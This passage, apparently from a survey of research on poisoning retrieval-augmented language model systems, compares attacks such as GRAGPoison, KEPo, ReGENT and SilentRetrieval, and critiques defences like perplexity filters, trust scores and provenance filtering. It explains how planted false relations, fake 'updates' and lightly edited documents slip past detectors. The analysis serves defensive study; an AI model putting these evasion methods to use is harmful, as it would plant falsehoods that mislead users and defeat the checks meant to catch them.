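Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the answer supported the attacker's chosen claim, and they still found that PoisonedRAG succeeded much less often on GraphRAG than on ordinary RAG. Its success rate averaged 79.8 percent on ordinary RAG. On GraphRAG, it averaged 40.1 percent with local search, which answers from individual entities and relations. It averaged only 10.7 percent with global search, which answers from community summaries, where a few planted texts can't easily dominate.

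### One false relation, several questions

GRAGPoison attacks a step in the reasoning instead of the final answer. "Where did the bridge's designer train?" and "What else did the bridge's designer build?" both depend on the relation between the bridge and its designer, Kessel. If planted text causes the graph to link the bridge to Tobias Renn instead, both answers will be wrong, even though the text mentions neither Renn's training nor any other bridge.

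When GPT-4o wrote the text, each false relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 targeted questions on average. Answers to a sample of other questions did not change, so a defender who spot-checks the system with random questions would be unlikely to notice the attack.

The figure of 2.3 to 3.4 depends heavily on the questions. Liang and colleagues built some of their questions using MuSiQue's labels for shared relations, and they acknowledge that the attack saves text only when the targets overlap. Across all the MuSiQue targets, GRAGPoison needed 122 tokens (the word pieces a model reads) per question, and PoisonedRAG needed 148. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 68 percent, but when GPT-4o wrote the text, the largest saving was 32 percent, on the geography questions, where GRAGPoison used 68 percent as much text as PoisonedRAG. When the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote it, the saving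 reached 58 percent.

An attacker who wants to change only one answer saves no tokens by planting a false relation. Multiplying the tokens per question by the questions per relation gives roughly 270 to 430 tokens for each false relation, about two to three times what PoisonedRAG plants for a single question.

### Text as the price of success

Most of that text is there to make the false relation look well connected. The claim that Renn designed the bridge, on its own, gives Renn's node one edge. Further claims about Renn and the bridge add more edges, so the system ranks the relation higher and a community summary is more likely to include it.

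Adding three supporting relations to a false one raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percent. Liang and colleagues generally write "percent" for percentage points, and if they do so here, the false relation without support did worse than PoisonedRAG on all four sets of questions. Going from five supporting relations to ten added only about one point. Repeating the same text hardly helped either, so the attacker has to add new claims, each of which someone could check.

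In these tests, unlike in the main experiment, the attacker knew the part of the graph behind each question. The results show what supporting relations contribute when the attacker has guessed the graph correctly.

The size of the collection seems to matter much less than the amount of support for the false relation. Liang and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue graph from a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the documents, and GRAGPoison's success rate fell only from 92.5 to 89.2 percent. Adding honest documents about other subjects does little to make the attack less effective.

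KEPo puts its material into one longer text per question. Chen and colleagues varied the length of that text on a set of questions about stories and found that success rose quickly at first, more slowly beyond about 100 words, and hardly at all beyond 120. They describe texts of fewer than 60 words as too short to cover both the true fact and the false one, which makes it hard to connect the false claim to the existing graph, although the attack sometimes worked with texts that short.

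At a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, 100 words is about 130 tokens, close to the number GRAGPoison uses per question. The two attacks divide the text very differently, though. GRAGPoison's texts have at most 30 tokens each, so it needs roughly nine to fourteen of them for each false relation.

GRAGPoison's supporting texts may form a cluster, as the documents in *CamoDocs* did. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence for ordinary RAG that removes suspicious clusters. It acknowledges that these clusters are harder to detect when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents, and that honest documents which agree closely can look coordinated too. Such a defence could look for a cluster among GRAGPoison's supporting texts, at least before the system turns them into a graph, but it would have very little to detect in KEPo's single text.

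KEPo also has a version that links the texts planted for different questions, so that they support one another. Linking them raised average success on GraphRAG from 72.2 to 73.1 percent with local search and from 31.7 to 33.1 percent with global search. But after finding one planted text, a defender could use the links to help find the others, so an attacker who cares about stealth would probably do better without the links.

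### How much success depends on the definition

GRAGPoison looks very different in the hands of other researchers:

| Study | What counted as success | GRAGPoison's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Any wrong answer | 75.8 to 96.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, local search | The answer supports the attacker's claim and does not contradict itself | 28.7 to 80.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, global search | The same | 6.7 to 12.9% |
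| He, on LightRAG | The answer gives the attacker's value, omits the correct one and is not a refusal | 14.7% |

The definition can't explain the whole difference. Liang and colleagues also ran a version that aimed for a particular wrong answer, and it succeeded on 73.8 to 95.0 percent of questions. (Their comparison figures for PoisonedRAG in that test match the any-wrong-answer figures to the decimal on all four sets, so they may not have measured the baseline separately.)

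The later studies also changed the attack. Chen and colleagues rebuilt GRAGPoison from its description and allowed it one planted text per question, which may have left out much of the support it relies on. They tested it on a simplified version of GraphRAG. On MuSiQue, the only dataset both groups used, their local-search result was 80.2 percent, not very far below the original 89.2. The much lower figures came from medical guidelines, stories and global search.

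In the test on building regulations, He left out the claim that the false relation is recent, which Liang and colleagues had found to add 18.3 points on average. Without it, GRAGPoison succeeded on 22 of 150 targets, compared with 33 for planted texts in the style of PoisonedRAG. The attack did considerably more damage than its success rate suggests, because the correct value disappeared from about half of the answers.

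A strict definition of success can miss a deception that works. He also planted three invented amendment notices, each changing one number in the regulations. All 18 answers repeated the false number and said that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original rule. None counted as a success, because the answers still gave the true number as the old one, but a builder reading them would have used the false number.

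### Perplexity in practice

Liang and colleagues tried to separate planted text from clean text by perplexity. The AUC was 0.53 for text written by GPT-4o, barely better than guessing, and 0.68 for text written by Llama. For the Llama text, a cut-off that caught 80 percent of the planted text also flagged 60 percent of the clean text.

Suppose the archive's 10,000 passages include ten poisoned ones written by Llama. The filter would flag eight of them along with about 5,994 clean passages, so roughly one flagged passage in 750 would be poisoned. An archivist who read 6,000 passages chosen at random would expect to find six of the ten, only two fewer than with the filter.

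Removing the flagged passages automatically would be worse, since the graph would lose most of the archive's history.

This attack can be both stealthy and successful. GPT-4o's text was harder to detect than Llama's, and it also succeeded more often on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, cybersecurity, their success rates were almost equal. Both models date from 2024.

The scores are as doubtful as those for PoisonedRAG, because Liang and colleagues named the same unsuitable scoring model, cl100k_base. They are also noisy, because each text has at most 30 tokens to average over. Liang and colleagues expected model-written text to have high perplexity, but later studies of planted text found the opposite. Reversing the filter to flag low perplexity would not help here, because the AUC would go from 0.53 to 0.47.

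Chen and colleagues make a theoretical argument about a related quantity, conditional perplexity. It measures how surprising a new text *Y* is to a model that has just read the existing facts *X*:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here |*Y*| is the number of tokens in the new text. KEPo starts from the true claim and leads up to the false one, as though knowledge had changed over time, and argues that this makes the whole text less surprising. Part of the effect comes from averaging the false claim with less surprising text. If a false claim of 20 tokens has a conditional perplexity of 100, and a lead-up of 20 tokens has one of 25, their combined perplexity is 50, even if the claim itself is as surprising as before.

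The argument is reasonable, but it concerns how well the text fits the existing facts, whereas a perplexity filter normally scores the new text alone. Chen and colleagues did not include such a filter among the defences they tested.

### Checking the question or the answer

One defense is to reword the user's question and leave the documents unchanged. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each question, GRAGPoison's success rate fell by 0 to 2.9 points. A small drop is expected, because "Who designed the bridge?" and "Who was the bridge's designer?" lead to the same node. Letting the answering model use its own general knowledge lowered the success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points, with the largest effect on the medical questions.

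Liang and colleagues also checked whether the model reasoned consistently, since a conflict between true and false text might make its reasoning vary between answers. They generated three answers to each question from the same retrieved material, with a little randomness, and had a language model compare the reasoning. The check stopped roughly 10 percent of the successful attacks on geography and medicine but was ineffective on cybersecurity.

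The check seems to have a fairly basic weakness in that it is most likely to catch attacks that were close to failing. Disagreement among the three answers shows that the retrieved material is balanced between two claims, but a strong attack makes one claim dominate. If most of what the model reads about the bridge names Renn, it will name Renn in all three answers, for the same reasons.

Users can't rely on a hesitant tone to spot wrong answers either. When He compared answers from clean and poisoned collections, accuracy was 21.6 points lower with the poisoned collection, but the share of answers in strong, unhedged language was only 4.3 points lower.

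KEPo's own defence tests add little evidence of stealth. Chen and colleagues tried paraphrasing the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious commands. The attack's success rate changed by at most 0.6 points from its starting values of 41.6 and 43.3 percent, and at least 98.6 percent of the planted tokens survived. But two of the three defences target commands, and KEPo's text contains none, only a false account of the facts.

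### Trust scores for sources

The most effective defence that Liang and colleagues tried was to tell the system how much to trust each text. They added a short statement to every paragraph, rating clean sources five out of five and questionable ones three out of five. On MuSiQue, this cut GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2 to 45.7 percent.

This is a best case, because the experimenters knew which text they had planted and gave low scores to exactly that text. A real defender would have to score sources without knowing which were poisoned. If the defender recognised only half of the poisoned sources as questionable, and the others worked as well as they did with no defence, attack success would be about 67 percent. The test also had no honest but obscure sources with low scores, so it can't show how much accurate information the system would learn to discount. An edited page of the kind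 that Wen and colleagues studied would keep its original high score.

The remaining 45.7 percent is high for a defender with perfect knowledge. Some of it may be ordinary error, since any wrong answer counted. The rest suggests that a model will often rely on a claim despite a cautionary label. The label was also only a sentence in the source text, so the extraction step could have dropped it. Liang and colleagues propose carrying the scores through indexing, retrieval and answering, which would require re-engineering GraphRAG.

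He's filter makes stronger use of provenance by withholding any passage that comes from an unlisted document. Against GRAGPoison, it cut the attack's success rate from 15.7 to 2.3 percent and raised correct answers to the targeted questions from 42.1 to 85.7 percent, and the system refused no questions. In one run with the filter, about 55 planted passages per question were still among the candidates, but none reached the answering model.

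The filter removed everything that was not on its list, without judging whether a passage was true. Its protection therefore depends on how well the list is chosen, and false claims could still get through in the graph's descriptions. The filter's settings also mattered a great deal, since a variant that used a different route through the graph lowered accuracy on clean questions by 32 points.

One further layer compared numerical relations in the graph with a table of official values and removed contradictions. It made no measurable difference, because the planted text made false claims about where a rule applied and didn't change the numbers. Another layer checked each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cited. The attack success rate fell to 4.6 percent, but the system refused 72 percent of the targeted questions, and its accuracy on untargeted ones fell from 89.7 to 15.4 percent.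 He argues that researchers should always report refusals beside the attack success rate, since a system can lower that rate by refusing to answer.

### Checking whether an update is real

GRAGPoison and KEPo both present the false relation as a change to an older fact, which would explain why the rest of the collection disagrees. A defender could test whether that change happened. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary RAG, without using source reputation. The system collects conflicting claims from the retrieved passages and classifies each conflict by whether it appears to be a genuine update, appears to be a manipulation, or can't be resolved. For an update, it looks for a specific event that connects the old claim to the new one.

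If one page credits Kessel and another credits Renn "according to recent research", the system would not accept the second as an update, because no specific event supports it. An attacker can invent such an event, however. When the planted text included a made-up date or event, the system misclassified 8.6 percent of manipulations as genuine updates, compared with 16.2 percent for the best earlier method. The error rate rose to 16.0 percent against an adaptive attack that also added supporting facts and tailored its text to the system's criteria. That attack succeeded 23.1 percent of the time.

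The defence recognised only 83.4 percent of honest updates, and for 5.9 percent of questions it removed evidence that it should have kept. Nie and colleagues built their test set with equal numbers of each kind of conflict and two directions of manipulation, so half of the cases were manipulations. In a real archive, corrections by honest historians would greatly outnumber forgeries, so most of the alarms might well be false.

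The system also needs both versions, because there is no conflict to examine if it retrieves only the page about Renn. GraphRAG could itself cause the same problem, since a community summary written before any user asks a question may name only one designer. The check would then have to run while the system is building the graph.

He describes a 2026 protocol that uses timestamps and confidence to settle conflicts between relations before they enter the graph. But a rule that simply preferred the newer relation would help the attacker, whose page claims a later date and did arrive later.

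## Editing an existing document so that ordinary retrieval selects it

In ordinary RAG, a false claim has no effect unless the retriever returns it. Suppose the archive holds an old newspaper column that credits Tobias Renn with "the new river crossing". The column already supports the attacker's claim, but it ranks fortieth for the question about the Marlow Street Bridge, so the language model never reads it. In *The Silent Saboteur*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a few words in such a document could get it retrieved and change the answer while keeping the text natural. They call their attack ReGENT.

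When querying the system, the attacker sees only its answers and whether it retrieved a given document. The attacker can also read the stored documents and add new ones but can't change existing ones, so ReGENT edits a copy of a document and adds the copy to the store.

### Three aims for a few words

The altered copy has to reach the top *k*, steer the answer and read naturally, and Mu and colleagues describe such attacks as a balance among these aims. In the archive, replacing "river crossing" with "Marlow Street Bridge" would bring the column closer to the question, and adding "designed" would bring it closer still. But each change takes the column further from what the newspaper printed, and a word taken from the question may not fit its new sentence. The changes that make the model rely on the column may also differ from those that raise its rank, so achieving both can mean changing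 more words.

ReGENT replaces words one at a time, learning by trial and error on a stand-in for the hidden retriever, and must keep the text at least 97 percent similar to the original. Song and colleagues trained the stand-in on 6,837 questions and the documents the system retrieved for them. A real attacker would presumably also have to ask the system thousands of questions, and whoever keeps the query log might notice them even if the altered document reads well.

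### What the attack achieved

Song and colleagues used 100 factual questions and 100 questions on controversial topics, such as whether Halloween should always fall on a Saturday. For the factual questions, the store held 8.8 million passages. An attack succeeded if the system answered a factual question wrongly or changed its stance on a controversial one. The system retrieved three documents per question, and the attacker added one.

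| Questions | Answering model | Hit rate | Attack success rate | Words changed | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama 3 8B | 65% | 45% | 4.2% | 99.4% |
| Factual | Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 44% | 4.6% | 99.3% |
| Factual | GPT-4o | 64% | 40% | 4.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial | Llama 3 8B | 79% | 47% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Controversial | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 41% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
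| Controversial | GPT-4o | 74% | 43% | 3.1% | 99.5% |

The documents averaged 110 to 121 words, so the attack typically changed four or five words. The differences between models are too small to rank them, since the margin of error on 100 questions is about 10 points either way.

Most of the editing seems to have helped the document get retrieved. When Song and colleagues stopped rewarding changes that steered the answer, the hit rate with Llama stayed the same, and the success rate fell by only 5 points on factual questions and 3 on controversial ones.

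They also compared ReGENT with cruder attacks on Llama. One added a plain statement of the false answer. Two others added a document containing an order to give a particular answer, and the second order was more forceful. They repeated the test for ReGENT and the two orders after warning the model about documents meant to force a response.

| Attack | Factual | Factual, with warning | Controversial | Controversial, with warning |
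|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGENT | 45% | 42% | 47% | 38% |
| Plain false statement | 40% | not tested | 38% | not tested |
| Simple order | 33% | 31% | 61% | 32% |
| Forceful order | 42% | 18% | 98% | 27% |

On controversial topics, ReGENT succeeded about half as often as the forceful order against an unprotected system. With the warning in place, ReGENT succeeded more often than the order. But ReGENT's text contains no orders, so a warning about them is a weak test of its stealth. Song and colleagues tested no other defence, such as a perplexity filter, a grammar check or a spam filter.

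Song and colleagues required altered documents to be at least 97 percent similar to the originals throughout, so their results can't show how success depends on the permitted amount of change. They say that a higher minimum would weaken the attack and a lower one would make the text less natural, but give no figures. Most of the altered documents were more than 99 percent similar to the original, so the minimum probably had little effect on them.

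### Ratings by people

Three people rated the documents for grammar and harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw only cases where ReGENT and both kinds of order had succeeded, which left 17 factual and 49 controversial questions. ReGENT's documents averaged 4.49 and 4.22, while the orders averaged between 1.17 and 1.81.

Text easily looks natural next to a bare order. The plain false statement would have been a much better comparison, because it probably reads naturally too and it succeeded on 40 percent of the factual questions. ReGENT's five-point lead over it could easily be chance. Without ratings for the plain statement, there is no evidence that ReGENT's extra work makes a false claim stealthier than stating it plainly.

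The raters also saw unaltered documents mixed in with the others, but the paper doesn't report the scores for these. The edits could have lowered the ratings noticeably, if the originals averaged 5, or hardly at all, if they averaged 4.6.

The published examples read worse than the ratings suggest. One question asks which organ produces enzymes that can digest fats. In the altered document, the liver is "a that organ" and helps with "the breakdown of dietary produces". Both "that" and "produces" come from the question, so these errors seem to result from the conflict between retrieval and naturalness. The edit changed six of 68 words, or 8.8 percent, about twice the average. In the other example, a claim about pedestrian deaths became "43% more Halloween dying on the holiday".

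A careful reader would notice any of these phrases, but a perplexity filter might not flag the passage. Under the assumptions of the earlier 400-word example, three jarring words would raise the perplexity of this 68-word passage only from 20 to about 24.5.

The example also shows that the paper's count of successes may be generous. The manipulated answer names the correct organ, the pancreas, as well as the liver. It also repeats the phrase "dietary produces" when explaining where the information came from, which might make a user suspicious.

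### Ratings by a language model

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The RAG Paradox* that planted documents must look natural because many systems show users the sources behind an answer. Their attack, PARADOX, plants new documents instead of altering existing ones. For each question, they had GPT-4 rate one of the five planted documents from 1 to 5 on whether it read like real informative writing and whether it stood on its own or seemed tailored to the question.

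The table compares PARADOX with PoisonedRAG and two attacks that produce much clumsier text. HotFlip swaps word pieces to improve retrieval, and Vec2Text generates text from the question's vector. The last column shows how often the system still answered Natural Questions correctly when Contriever retrieved the candidates and a second model re-sorted them.

| Attack | Rating, Natural Questions | Rating, HotpotQA | Rating, medical exam questions | Accuracy after re-sorting |
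|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADOX | 4.78 | 4.79 | 4.91 | 6.5% |
| PoisonedRAG | 4.30 | 3.79 | 2.83 | 9.6% |
| HotFlip | 2.22 | 2.20 | 1.23 | 8.3% |
| Vec2Text | 1.12 | 1.08 | 2.48 | 31.8% |

Without an attack, accuracy after re-sorting was 40.6 percent.

PoisonedRAG probably received a low rating on the medical questions because its documents open with the question. These questions can be long descriptions of a patient, which look odd when repeated in full. GPT-4's instructions allowed a document to repeat the question where that seemed natural.

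PARADOX's more natural text made its documents somewhat harder to retrieve. With Contriever on Natural Questions, the system retrieved an average of 3.66 of its five documents, compared with 4.84 for PoisonedRAG. Yet PARADOX succeeded more often, at 81.8 percent against 66.1 percent with GPT-4o answering. An attack counted as successful if the system retrieved a planted document and its response omitted the correct answer. PARADOX's text disputes the correct answer and calls it outdated, which may have more than offset the lower retrieval rate.

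Choi and colleagues did not test whether a high naturalness rating helps a document get past a poison detector. Their two defences were the re-sorting and a method that ignored retrieved documents that didn't seem to improve the answer, and both are based on usefulness. After re-sorting, HotFlip's broken text (rated 2.22) did almost as much damage as PARADOX's fluent text (rated 4.78), which suggests that re-sorting doesn't measure naturalness.

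The ratings have no baseline either, because GPT-4 did not rate genuine passages. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's judgements can be subjective and inconsistent. They also acknowledge that a single set of criteria may be unfair to specialised fields, where writing often focuses on a particular question.

### Similar to which original?

ReGENT's similarity scores of over 99 percent are weaker evidence of stealth than they seem, because for most of the factual questions the original was already false. The collection had no suitable document, so GPT-4o wrote one containing the wrong answer, and ReGENT then altered it until it ranked higher. In those cases, the scores measure how close the altered text stayed to another false text. Calculating the scores also requires the original, and anyone who has it could compare the two versions directly.

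On the controversial topics, the genuine originals remained in the store. High similarity may work against the attacker here, because a check for duplicates could find the two nearly identical documents. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports that a ready-made filter in LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM retrieval systems, treats documents as redundant at a similarity of 0.95. ReGENT's copies would probably exceed that, although scores from different models aren't strictly comparable. But the filter might remove the genuine document and keep the altered one. In Frias's tests, it dropped one of two disagreeing documents in 20 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model that supplied the vectors.

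### One changed fact

Similarity scores have a more basic problem. They usually measure the angle between the vectors *a* and *b* of two texts:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The score depends heavily on wording, and a single word can make a passage false, so a high score is not a reliable sign that two texts mean the same thing, though people often treat it as one.

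Suppose a page in the archive correctly states, "Ada Kessel designed the Marlow Street Bridge, which opened in 1911." The table compares two other sentences with this one. The last column gives the Jaccard similarity, calculated from distinct words instead of the edges used for the graphs earlier.

| Sentence | True? | Word overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Kessel designed the Marlow Street Bridge, which opened in 1931. | No | 10 of 12, or 0.83 |
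| The crossing at Marlow Street, opened in 1911, was the work of Ada Kessel. | Yes | 8 of 16, or 0.50 |

The false sentence looks much closer to the original than the true one does. The modification ratio also fails to distinguish a false edit from a harmless one, since changing "1911" to "1931" and changing "designed" to "planned" each alter one word in eleven. Counting characters doesn't help either, as *MindCopilot* notes that edit distance treats a change from 273 K to 298 K as trivial.

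Vector similarity can also favor a false near-copy over a faithful rewrite, even though vectors are meant to capture meaning as well as wording. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared each of 8,327 passages with a near-copy that changed one fact and with a faithful rewrite. Average similarity to the originals was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the rewrites, and the near-copy scored higher in 99.58 percent of cases. The test was hard because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. Adeola also used only one small model. Even after training specifically for this task, the model ranked the faithful rewrite first only 29 percent of the time.

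The passages in Adeola's collection averaged 116 words, about the same as ReGENT's documents. An edited passage can therefore be 99 percent similar to the original and still have a changed fact.

A negation can be just as hard to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that grant funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Such edits are also easy to make. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) corrupts retrieved passages with simple rules that swap a name, change a number or insert a negation, and the text stays fluent. One such edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Madrid.

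Frias found the same weakness in a working system, which used similarity with a cut-off of 0.60 to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, well within the range of scores for the harmful changes.

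The vectors do contain some information that distinguishes reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. The tests were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task. The best cut-off also shifted with the amount of shared wording, so no single value worked well for both light edits and complete rewrites.

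## Planting a document that passes a fluency check and human readers

A similarity score needs an original for comparison. Filters that screen new documents and readers who come across a planted page usually don't have one, so they have to judge the text on its own. In *SilentRetrieval*, Jiachen Qian tests an attack of the same name that aims to get past both. The attacker scores each planted document with GPT-2 and rejects versions whose perplexity exceeds a set limit. Qian also had people rate a sample of the documents alongside genuine ones.

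The attacker copies the genuine passage that ranks first for the question, changes some of its words and adds a sentence making the false claim. In the archive, the attacker might copy the page on the Marlow Street Bridge, reword it lightly and add a last sentence crediting Tobias Renn. The original page stays in the store. To choose the word changes, the attacker needs full access to the retriever, or to a similar one for practice.

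An attacker can reach a low perplexity much more easily by starting from a genuine passage, because the score averages over the whole document and most of it is ordinary prose. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured this effect on planted medical passages. A perplexity filter missed 6 percent of the passages as first written and 36 percent after the researchers padded them with genuine prose. When they shuffled the words in the padding, the filter caught every passage.

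### Five attacks under the same conditions

Qian reran four earlier attacks alongside the new one. Each attack planted one document per question in a store of 361,000 passages, using 3,452 questions from Natural Questions. Contriever retrieved the passages, Llama 2 7B wrote the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

The earlier attacks include Zhong and colleagues' gibberish passages and a version of PoisonedRAG. Joint-GCG tunes its text to the retriever and the answering model together, and GASLITE tunes its text to the retriever while keeping it fluent. The last column of the table shows each success rate multiplied by the share of documents that pass a filter with a cut-off of 50. This calculation assumes that the blocked documents would have been as effective as those that pass.

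| Attack | Mean perplexity | Hit rate, top 10 | Attack success rate | Caught by the filter | Success left after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 847 | 72.3% | 38.4% | 94.2% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 413 | 78.6% | 48.2% | 78.6% | 10% |
| Joint-GCG | 156 | 81.2% | 62.8% | unclear | unclear |
| GASLITE | 39 | 76.8% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 39% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32 | 84.6% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 52% |

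Clean passages had a mean perplexity of 28.

Without a filter, Joint-GCG is the most successful attack by about 5 points. With one, it would probably fall well behind, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. In the main text, the filter caught 94.2 percent of Joint-GCG's documents, but in the table of detection results, that figure is listed for Zhong and colleagues' attack and Joint-GCG is missing. The table is more likely to be right, because the filter caught 78.6 percent of PoisonedRAG's documents, and it would be odd if it caught more of Joint-GCG's, whose mean perplexity is much lower.

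The comparison also makes PoisonedRAG look easier to detect than it is. Kumar and Sahaym ran a GPT-2 filter on the GPT-4-written passages that Zou and colleagues released, and caught only 19 percent of them at a 5 percent false-positive rate. Qian's filter caught 78.6 percent at nearly the same false-positive rate. Qian probably reran the other version of PoisonedRAG, which tunes individual words to the retriever and produces rougher text. The reported computing time of 12 minutes per document also suggests this, since a model can write a short passage in seconds. The fluent version might have come much closer to SilentRetrieval.

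The success rates may also be too high. When Qian left out the false claim, so that the planted documents were only reworded genuine passages, GPT-4 still counted 21.3 percent of the answers as successes. These must be ordinary errors that happened to match the attacker's answer, or mistakes in GPT-4's judging. If such errors add equally to the full attack's 57.5 percent success rate, the false claim itself accounts for only about 36 points of it. They could also explain why the gibberish passages reached 38.4 percent here, when Zou and colleagues got 1 to 3 percent from passages of that kind. However, the rate of such errors doesn't seem to be constant, because adding the false claim to an otherwise unaltered passage gave a lower success rate of 14.7 percent.

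The five success rates rose by 11 to 16 points when Qian used the cruder rule that Zou and colleagues had used, which counts an attack as successful whenever the target answer appears in the output.

Qian tested SilentRetrieval with four answering models, all several generations old. The attack succeeded on 48.6 to 57.5 percent of questions with these models, and Qian did not test stronger ones.

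### What a stricter limit costs

The five attacks differ in many ways besides fluency, so comparing them can't isolate what fluency costs. Qian also ran SilentRetrieval with different perplexity limits, which is a much better test:

| Perplexity limit | Mean perplexity of planted documents | Hit rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
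| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

Making the planted text more fluent barely reduces the attack's success at first. Lowering the limit from 80 to 50 brought the text close to the clean average of 28.4 and reduced success by 1.6 points, about the margin of error for 3,452 questions. Lowering it from 50 to 30 reduced success by another 8.3 points, which is about eight times as much for each point taken off the limit.

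Most of that drop comes from the document being retrieved less often. The hit rate also fell by 8.3 points in the second step, and at all three limits the attack succeeded about two-thirds as often as its document was retrieved. A tight limit leaves the attacker fewer words to choose from when trying to raise the document's rank, but it doesn't seem to make the false claim much less convincing to the model.

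With a limit of 30, the planted documents were more predictable than the average genuine passage, and the attack still worked on almost half of the questions. Qian chose 50 as the standard limit because 95 percent of clean passages score below 48.6. A defender who set a filter's cut-off at 30 would lower the attack's success rate by 8 points but would also reject about 45 percent of genuine passages, if clean scores roughly follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 12.7.

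The attacker could also make up the loss by planting more documents. Planting three per question raised success from 57.5 to 69.2 percent at the standard limit. But three reworded copies of one passage would closely resemble one another, so a clustering defence like the one that caught many of the documents in *CamoDocs* might catch them too. Qian did not measure this.

### What a flagged document is worth

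At a cut-off of 50, the filter flags just under 5 percent of clean passages and 8.7 percent of SilentRetrieval's documents, so it does only slightly better than flagging passages at random.

To see what this means for someone reading the flagged documents, let *π* be the share of the store that is poisoned, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. These determine the filter's precision:

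$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In Qian's main test, 0.96 percent of the store was poisoned. With *r* at 0.087 and *f* at 0.05, the filter would flag about 300 planted documents and 18,000 clean ones, a precision of 1.7 percent. Someone who read the same number of randomly chosen documents would find about 170 planted ones, so the filter saves less than half of the reading needed to find a given number of planted documents.

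The reader's job isn't easy even when the text is easy to catch. With *r* at 0.942, the figure for the gibberish passages, the filter would find almost all of them, but its precision would be only about 15 percent, meaning that more than five in six of its alarms would be false.

A real store would probably have a much smaller share of poisoned documents, because Qian planted one for each of the 3,452 test questions. If the same documents were planted in a store of 21 million passages, about one in 3,500 flagged documents would come from SilentRetrieval. Even if the planted documents were gibberish, only about one in 320 flagged documents would be a planted one.

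*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, an ICLR 2026 paper, makes a claim that these figures help to interpret: existing attacks differ so sharply from ordinary text that a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of at least 0.9. The paper's own attack, DirtyRAG, is meant to avoid this weakness, and the attacker doesn't need to know the user's question in advance.

If the scores of clean and planted text follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 catches only about 57 percent of the planted text at a 5 percent false-positive rate. With 0.96 percent of the store poisoned, about one in ten flagged documents would actually be planted.

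Nor does the claim hold for every earlier attack. Kumar and Sahaym measured an AUC of 0.773 on PoisonedRAG's released passages. On medical passages that they wrote themselves to the same pattern, the AUC was 0.993. The filter's usefulness varied enormously between collections:

| Collection | Planted text caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 19% |
| Medical | 95% |
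| Financial | 0% |
| Legal | 61% |

The financial result probably reflects the genuine text more than the planted text. The financial questions came from collections built around company reports, whose many tables and figures tend to have high perplexity. A cut-off high enough to let through 95 percent of such text will also let through ordinary prose. The tests used only 40 questions per collection, but a difference between 0 and 95 percent is too large to be chance.

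Kumar and Sahaym also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. Twelve gave no false-positive rate at the cut-off the defence would use. Without that rate, a reader can't calculate how likely a flagged document is to be poisoned.

### Ten readers and 600 documents

Qian's human study is much better than the ones for ReGENT and PARADOX because it includes ratings for genuine text. Ten people with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents in random order, 150 clean and 150 from each of three attacks. They scored fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4.

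| Documents | Fluency | Coherence | Plausibility | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The readers flagged 22 of SilentRetrieval's documents and 11 of the clean ones. Qian reports a *p*-value of about 0.064, which means that if readers were equally likely to flag both kinds, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant.

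Qian rightly warns against concluding that people can't tell the planted documents from genuine ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in flagging rates runs from roughly zero to 14 points, so the result doesn't rule out a large difference. If readers really do flag the planted documents twice as often, a study of this size would miss the difference about half the time. Qian would have needed about 300 documents of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

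The average ratings, for which Qian reports no significance test, show that the readers did see a difference. Ratings between 1 and 5 can only be so scattered. If their mean is *μ*, their variance can't exceed

$$\sigma^2 \le (5-\mu)(\mu-1)$$

For suspiciousness, this gives at most 2.88 for the planted documents and 1.50 for the clean ones. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore at most

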